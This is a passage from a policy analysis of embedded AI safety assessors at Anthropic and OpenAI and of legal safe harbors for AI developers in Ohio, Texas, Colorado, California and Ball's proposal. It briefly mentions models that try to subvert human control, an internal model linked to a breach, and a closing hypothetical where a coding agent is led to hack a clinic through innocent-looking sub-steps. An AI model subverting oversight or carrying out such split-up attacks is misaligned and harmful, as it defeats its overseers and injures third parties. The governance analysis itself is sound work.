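| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can redact material in preset categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential facts, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
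| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably a second study of monitoring | Samples of model versions, training records and alerts from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential facts and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions; nothing about models used only inside the company |
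| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of the models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's program much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI may be retreating from that promise. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work because Goodfire's main audience is the company it is assessing.

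The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in the table. The Hugging Face breach came mainly from an internal model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behavior in such a model, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings.

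Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumors. But if an engineer admits over lunch that a monitor was switched off, Apollo can investigate the claim but can't publish it until one of those conditions is met.

Assessors can at least report limits on what they could see or publish. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI granted or refused, and Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. METR used the same right when it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind its estimate of research acceleration. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from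 exceptions it notes.

Payment, the main problem in Gujarat, matters less in at least one of these arrangements. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and a place to work. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the project and decides whether to grant further access. An assessor that wants more access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company doesn't pay it. Transluce expects to do a larger assessment in early 2027, but the details are undecided.

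*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bars employees' relatives, romantic partners and housemates from reviewing the company's Risk Reports, but it does not bar employees' friends.

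METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can impose penalties. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

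None of the five arrangements certifies that a company has met a stated criterion. METR gives its opinion of a risk, and Goodfire helps find faults. Apollo comes closest, because OpenAI has given it four claims to assess, such as "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion." (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) But OpenAI has not published how many attempts an evaluation needs to count as strong, or whether one case of subversion in 10,000 would make the claim false.

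Under its policy, Anthropic will hire a third party about once a year to review whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review will focus "on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report within six months of the last one without judging whether the report was right.

### When two assessors disagree

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how hard it is to check an argument. Anthropic considered its argument good enough to publish, but METR found the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, led METR to agree that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. If the law had required a "strong argument", the two could have agreed about the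 danger but disagreed about whether Anthropic had complied.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". This is a matter of counting, so nobody with the survey results could reasonably dispute it.

Statisticians measure agreement between two assessors with a number called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two assessors agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose both read the same 20 safety arguments and each calls ten of them strong. They agree on 14, so pₒ is 0.7. By chance they would agree on half, so pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. If they instead used the same server logs to mark each halt as faster or slower than 35 seconds, kappa should be close to 1.

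Low agreement among assessors is especially harmful when the developer picks the assessor. If each assessor has a 30% chance of approving a borderline safety case, independently of the others, a developer that can quietly try five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of finding one who approves. If a regulator assigns the assessor at random, the chance stays at 30%. This difference would matter a great deal under proposals that let private certifiers give developers protection from liability.

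A numerical requirement helps only if everyone measures it the same way. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model "solves fewer than half of the hacking challenges" if one allows it ten attempts and a better harness. The requirement has to specify the challenges, the number of attempts, the tools and the version of the model. Even then, assessors who agree on the result may both be wrong about whether the model is safe.

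Before giving a requirement legal weight, lawmakers could test whether assessors agree on when it has been met by having several teams assess the same files separately. If the teams disagreed about which arguments were strong, drafters could find the claims that divided them and replace some with measurements. For claims that nobody can measure, the regulator could appoint a panel that publishes its reasons and dissents. This would at least stop a developer from choosing the only assessor who was convinced.

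## Safe harbors: what the laws and proposals require

Whoever writes a safe harbor has to make six decisions:

- **Yardstick:** which standard the company has to meet
- **Proof:** what evidence shows that it met the standard, and which side supplies it
- **Judge:** who decides whether the evidence is good enough
- **Claims:** which lawsuits or penalties the protection covers
- **Benefit:** what the company gets, from a helpful piece of evidence to a complete defence
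- **End:** what makes the protection lapse

One bad decision in writing a law can undo the others. For example, if a law set a precise limit on wrong doses from a medicines chatbot but let each company certify its own results, the precision would do little to protect patients.

### Ohio's defence for data breaches

In 2018, Ohio became the first state to give businesses a defence in court for adopting cybersecurity controls, according to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* requires a business seeking the defence to "create, maintain, and comply with" a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The list includes the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Center for Internet Security's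 controls and the ISO/IEC 27000 standards. Businesses already subject to certain federal security rules, such as those for health records, can follow those rules instead.

The listed documents differ greatly in how specific they are. The payment card industry's standard generally requires passwords of at least 12 characters, which a judge could check in minutes. NIST's framework describes outcomes, such as managing who has access to what, and lets the business choose the methods. A business that relies on the payment card standard must also conform to one of the general frameworks, while NIST's framework is enough by itself. Both routes lead to the same protection, so a business has little legal reason to choose the one that is easier to check.

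The business has to prove that it conformed, and Vorys warns that this may be difficult because many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. Each side would probably hire an expert, but the dispute would be narrower than in an ordinary negligence case because the experts would compare the program with a document instead of with everything a reasonable business might have done.

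Some of the weighing from negligence law remains, because the right scale for a security program depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, its resources, and the cost and availability of security tools. For example, a dentist with two computers doesn't need as large a program as a hospital does.

A business that meets the conditions has a complete defence to tort claims, such as negligence, alleging that poor security caused a data breach. A customer could still sue for breach of contract. When the publisher of a framework revises it, the business has one year to comply with the new version.

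### Texas and the words "substantially complies"

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. The attorney general enforces the act but must first give a company 60 days to cure a violation. A violation the company cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

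The law contains a rebuttable presumption that a company used reasonable care, and the company doesn't have to do anything to qualify for it. The presumption may not matter much, because the main prohibitions depend on the company's intent, not on how careful it was.

Under a separate clause, a defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework.

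Lawyers disagree about this clause. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance with a framework as a condition attached to violations that the company discovers itself. DLA Piper (2025) lists substantial compliance as a safe harbor in its own right. Only DLA Piper's reading would protect a company that followed NIST closely but learned of its violation from the attorney general. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's reading fits the wording better, since the clause ends with "an internal review process", and those words have no function if compliance alone is enough.

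Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that fear of negligence claims can discourage a company from investigating its risks, because the records may later help the people suing it. The Texas clause addresses this problem by rewarding self-discovery, but it doesn't explicitly require a company to fix what it finds. A court might add that condition, since protecting a company that found a violation and ignored it would make little sense.

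The meaning of "substantially complies" is harder to settle. NIST's profile lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. NIST does not say how many actions are enough, and it leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation. A court could choose among at least three tests:

1. Count the actions. A company that took 160 of 200 might pass. This is easy to check, but the company could leave out the 40 that cost most.
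2. Look at the purpose. In other areas, Texas courts have excused departures that don't seriously hinder the purpose of a requirement. The court would examine whether the missing actions mattered to the violation, so the company would learn only afterwards which ones it had needed.
3. Look at the reasons. The company would need a written explanation for each action it left out, as in the statement of applicability under ISO/IEC 42001.

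Suppose one developer of a companion chatbot takes 190 of the 200 actions but never tests conversations about self-harm. Another takes 120, including those tests, and explains why the other 80 don't apply. The first developer does better if a court counts actions, and the second does better if it considers purpose and reasons. None of the three tests sets how often a chatbot may encourage self-harm before its developer has failed.

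The company can also use any nationally or internationally recognised framework. If it uses NIST's profile, it must follow the most recent version, and Texas has no equivalent of the year Ohio gives companies to catch up.

Another clause protects a defendant if someone else uses its AI system in a prohibited way, even if the defendant doesn't follow any framework. Both clauses apply only to cases the attorney general brings under this law, so they give a developer no defence when an injured person sues it for negligence.

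### Colorado's repealed Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It offered companies a defence against the attorney general if they discovered a violation, cured it, and otherwise complied with NIST's AI framework or another recognised framework. The drafting was clearer than in Texas, because a company had to do all three.

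Nobody ever used that defence. The Act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It will apply from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A duty to give notice is much easier to check than a duty of reasonable care, but a company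 can send every required notice and still use a discriminatory tool.

### Ball's proposal for licensed private certifiers

The Ohio and Texas laws rely on existing frameworks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes that new private bodies, several of them licensed by a government commission, write the standards. A developer could choose one licensed body, meet its safety and security standards, and submit to an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

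The protection would not cover claims under consumer protection and civil rights laws, or claims over a model that escaped during testing and defrauded people. A developer would also lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

Ball mainly argues that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. If a fraudster uses the phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Human intelligence plays a part in everything people do, so nearly any misuse of an artificial version is foreseeable in some sense, so a developer could face claims over almost anything. Injured people would also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on Anthropic's model. If a business had deployed it harmfully, Anthropic would have been the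 easiest target, however small its part in the harm.

The comparison with telephones is imperfect because an AI developer, unlike a phone company, can train its product to refuse dangerous requests. It can also monitor how people use the product. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have recently heard claims against manufacturers that failed to install reasonably effective safeguards against misuse. Ball himself points out that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America.

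Ball would hold developers to a "heightened standard of care", which he deliberately leaves each private body to define. One might require 2,000 hours of expert attacks on a model's safeguards, while another might accept a written argument. The commission would check whether an applicant was technically able to do the certifications it planned, but Ball would not give it broad rulemaking power. Nobody in government would therefore have to weigh how much misuse is acceptable. In *Riegel*, the manufacturer won strong protection because the FDA had weighed the catheter's risks against its benefits; in *Lohr*, the FDA had not done this for the pacemaker lead, and the claims went ahead.

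Ball also offers weaker versions, one of which would limit full protection to incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that threshold, the developer would get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection at all. This would keep the threat of lawsuits for the largest disasters, though a developer can't pay more in damages than it has.

### California's SB 813

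A California bill, SB 813, originally took a similar approach but offered broader protection. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there. In the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and certification would have been an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out that this would have protected both the developer of a certified system and careless businesses that used it.

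Industry groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it lacked objective criteria, and asked what counted as "heightened care" or "acceptable mitigation of risk". Companies that might have benefited from the defence could not tell how to qualify for it.

In April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. An injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later amendments removed the presumption too.

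In June 2026, California's SB 813 still required a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final version, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, has neither the commission nor the two kinds of standard.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. No developer has to hire an auditor. An audited company may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

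Under SB 813, if a developer is sued, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The bill is therefore not a safe harbor. Either side can use the audit as evidence. For example, an injured person could show the jury a critical audit that the developer had ignored.

### Objections and replies

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did when factories chose and paid them. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's license, and all its clients would then lose their protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

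Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. If a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year and losing protection would cost $100 million, the lenient certifier is cheaper unless the developer thinks the chance of revocation is above 20% a year. A government might also hesitate to expose several leading developers to lawsuits at once because one of them had caused harm.

**Uncompensated victims.** If a company had released a certified self-driving system despite noticing serious safety problems, and the system had killed a pedestrian, the original SB 813 would have prevented the family from suing the company for negligence. The committee used this example to argue that immunity makes injured people absorb losses they didn't cause. Ball's proposal would not produce this result, because it excludes self-driving cars and covers only misuse by others. But under his proposal,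 the victim of a scam run with a certified model could sue only the scammer, who may be impossible to find.

Ball replies that lawsuits compensate people badly. Only about half the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays victims through an administrative process, which Ball's proposal lacks.

Van der Merwe and colleagues expect conditional protection to weaken companies' incentives to do more than the conditions require, and so to slow the development of better safety practices. In the earlier Hand formula example, the monitoring system cost $3 million a year and prevented an expected $6 million of harm to another company. If the developer had a complete defence and its certifier didn't require the monitor, the developer would save $3 million by leaving it out, and the other company would bear the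 expected $6 million of harm.

Supporters of SB 813 replied that independent experts could update their standards faster than a government agency could. But a certifier could add the monitor to its requirements only after someone discovers that it works, and a developer with full protection has less reason to pay for that research.

### What happened when doctors got safe harbors

A 1990 Maine law created a safe harbor of this kind for doctors. Doctors in four specialties who joined a program could use approved guidelines as an affirmative defence in malpractice cases. Lawmakers hoped to reduce defensive medicine, such as tests that doctors order mainly to avoid lawsuits. Twenty guidelines gained the force of state law on January 1, 1992, according to OMIC, an insurer of eye doctors.

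*Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges* reported that 90% of anesthesiologists and more than 97% of eligible radiologists had enrolled in the program, and that nobody had yet sued a participating doctor.

It is unknown whether Maine's safe harbor for doctors worked. GAO, the investigative agency of the U.S. Congress, reported in *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) that there was too little data to determine its effect on defensive medicine. The state's main insurer kept its records in six incompatible systems, and doctors had recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently. A legislature that creates a safe harbor for AI could avoid this problem by deciding at the start which incidents and lawsuits to record.

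In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues examined how a hypothetical safe harbor would have affected Oregon malpractice claims that closed between 2002 and 2009. Physicians reviewed the claims to see whether a guideline applied and whether following it would have made a difference.

The safe harbor would have had little effect on malpractice liability. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Medical Malpractice & Guideline Use* reports that reviewers could apply a guideline in only half the cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* reports that the safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in just 1% of claims, while Healthcare Dive puts the figure at three of 970 claims, or 0.3%.

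The possible effect on patients was larger. The Society of Hospital Medicine reports that the safe harbor would have prevented 15% of the bad outcomes, assuming doctors would have followed the guidelines to gain protection. A plausible reason for the difference is that doctors who follow a good guideline rarely lose malpractice cases anyway, so a safe harbor can do more by getting other doctors to follow it.

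The study relied on reviewers' judgment of old files, and no doctor in it was practicing under a safe harbor. It also couldn't count lawsuits that a real safe harbor might have discouraged.

The result offers limited support for AI safe harbors. Clinical guidelines often specify what a doctor should do for a particular condition, and trials may have shown that following them helps patients. NIST's profile contains many suggestions for developers but no comparable evidence that following them prevents a known share of injuries. A safe harbor would give developers a reason to follow the profile, but it is unknown how much safer this would make their systems. The reviewers also found no applicable guideline for half the claims in medicine, an old and well-studied profession, and the share of AI harms without one could easily be higher.

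### The safe harbors compared

| | Ohio | Texas | Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed) | Ball | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | "Reasonably conforms" to a listed security framework | For internal reviews, "substantially complies" with a recognised AI framework | NIST's AI framework or another recognised one | "Heightened" care, as each certifier defines it | An audit standard identified under the law |
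| Proof | The business shows that it conformed | The company shows how it discovered the violation | The company shows discovery, cure and compliance | A certificate and yearly audits | An audit report |
| Judge | A court | A court | A court | A licensed private body, with a court for the exceptions | A judge or jury |
| Claims | Tort claims over data breaches | State penalties and orders | State enforcement | Tort claims over misuse by others | Lawsuits over harm from AI |
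| Benefit | Complete defence | No liability to the state | Complete defence | No liability to the victim | Evidence only |
| End | One year after a revision, unless the business catches up | No grace period for a new version of NIST's profile | Repealed before it took effect | The developer loses its certificate, or the certifier its license | No protection to lose |

### A foreseeable harm outside the tests

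Suppose a developer sells a coding agent and has followed NIST's generative AI profile closely. The developer tests whether the agent refuses direct requests to break into computers, but not what happens if a user splits the job into small, innocent-looking steps, even though researchers have published this technique and the extra tests would have cost $100,000.

A user breaks into a clinic this way, copies its patient records and disables its computers. The outage delays a patient's treatment, which seriously injures her, and the user opens credit accounts in her name. She sues the clinic over the stolen records and the developer over her injury.

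Without a safe harbor, the developer could present its compliance as evidence of care. The patient's expert would answer that a reasonable company would have spent $100,000 to test for a known danger. The patient would also have to show that the tests would have led to a safeguard that stopped this attack. If she could, a jury might well decide for her.

**Ohio.** The clinic would have a complete defence to the claim over her records if its security program conformed to a framework listed in the state's law. The developer would have no defence under that law, because NIST's AI profile is not listed and her claim against the developer is for her injury, not the data breach.

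In Texas, the attorney general could not penalise the developer, because it never intended to encourage crime and the law protects it when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. The developer's compliance with NIST's profile would make no difference, and the patient could still sue it for negligence.

**Colorado.** The 2024 Act would not have applied, since it concerned discrimination.

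Under Ball's proposal, following NIST's profile would not by itself protect the developer. If a licensed body had certified the developer, the patient would lose her case against it unless she could prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Overlooking one published technique probably would not meet that standard, but ignoring an employee's warning about it might. If Ohio's defence also protected the clinic, she could recover damages only from the thief.

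Under the first version of SB 813, certification would have defeated the plaintiff's claim against the developer. The amended version would have let her use the published research to challenge the presumption of due care. The version that became law treats any audit as one more piece of evidence, so the jury can still decide that the developer should have run the missing tests.

A legislature could deal with the missing tests by protecting a developer only against the kinds of misuse it had tested for, with a published limit on failures. This developer would have no protection, and others would have a reason to test more widely. The drafters would have to define a "kind of misuse" carefully. If the category were "hacking", the developer could argue that its tests of direct requests had covered it.
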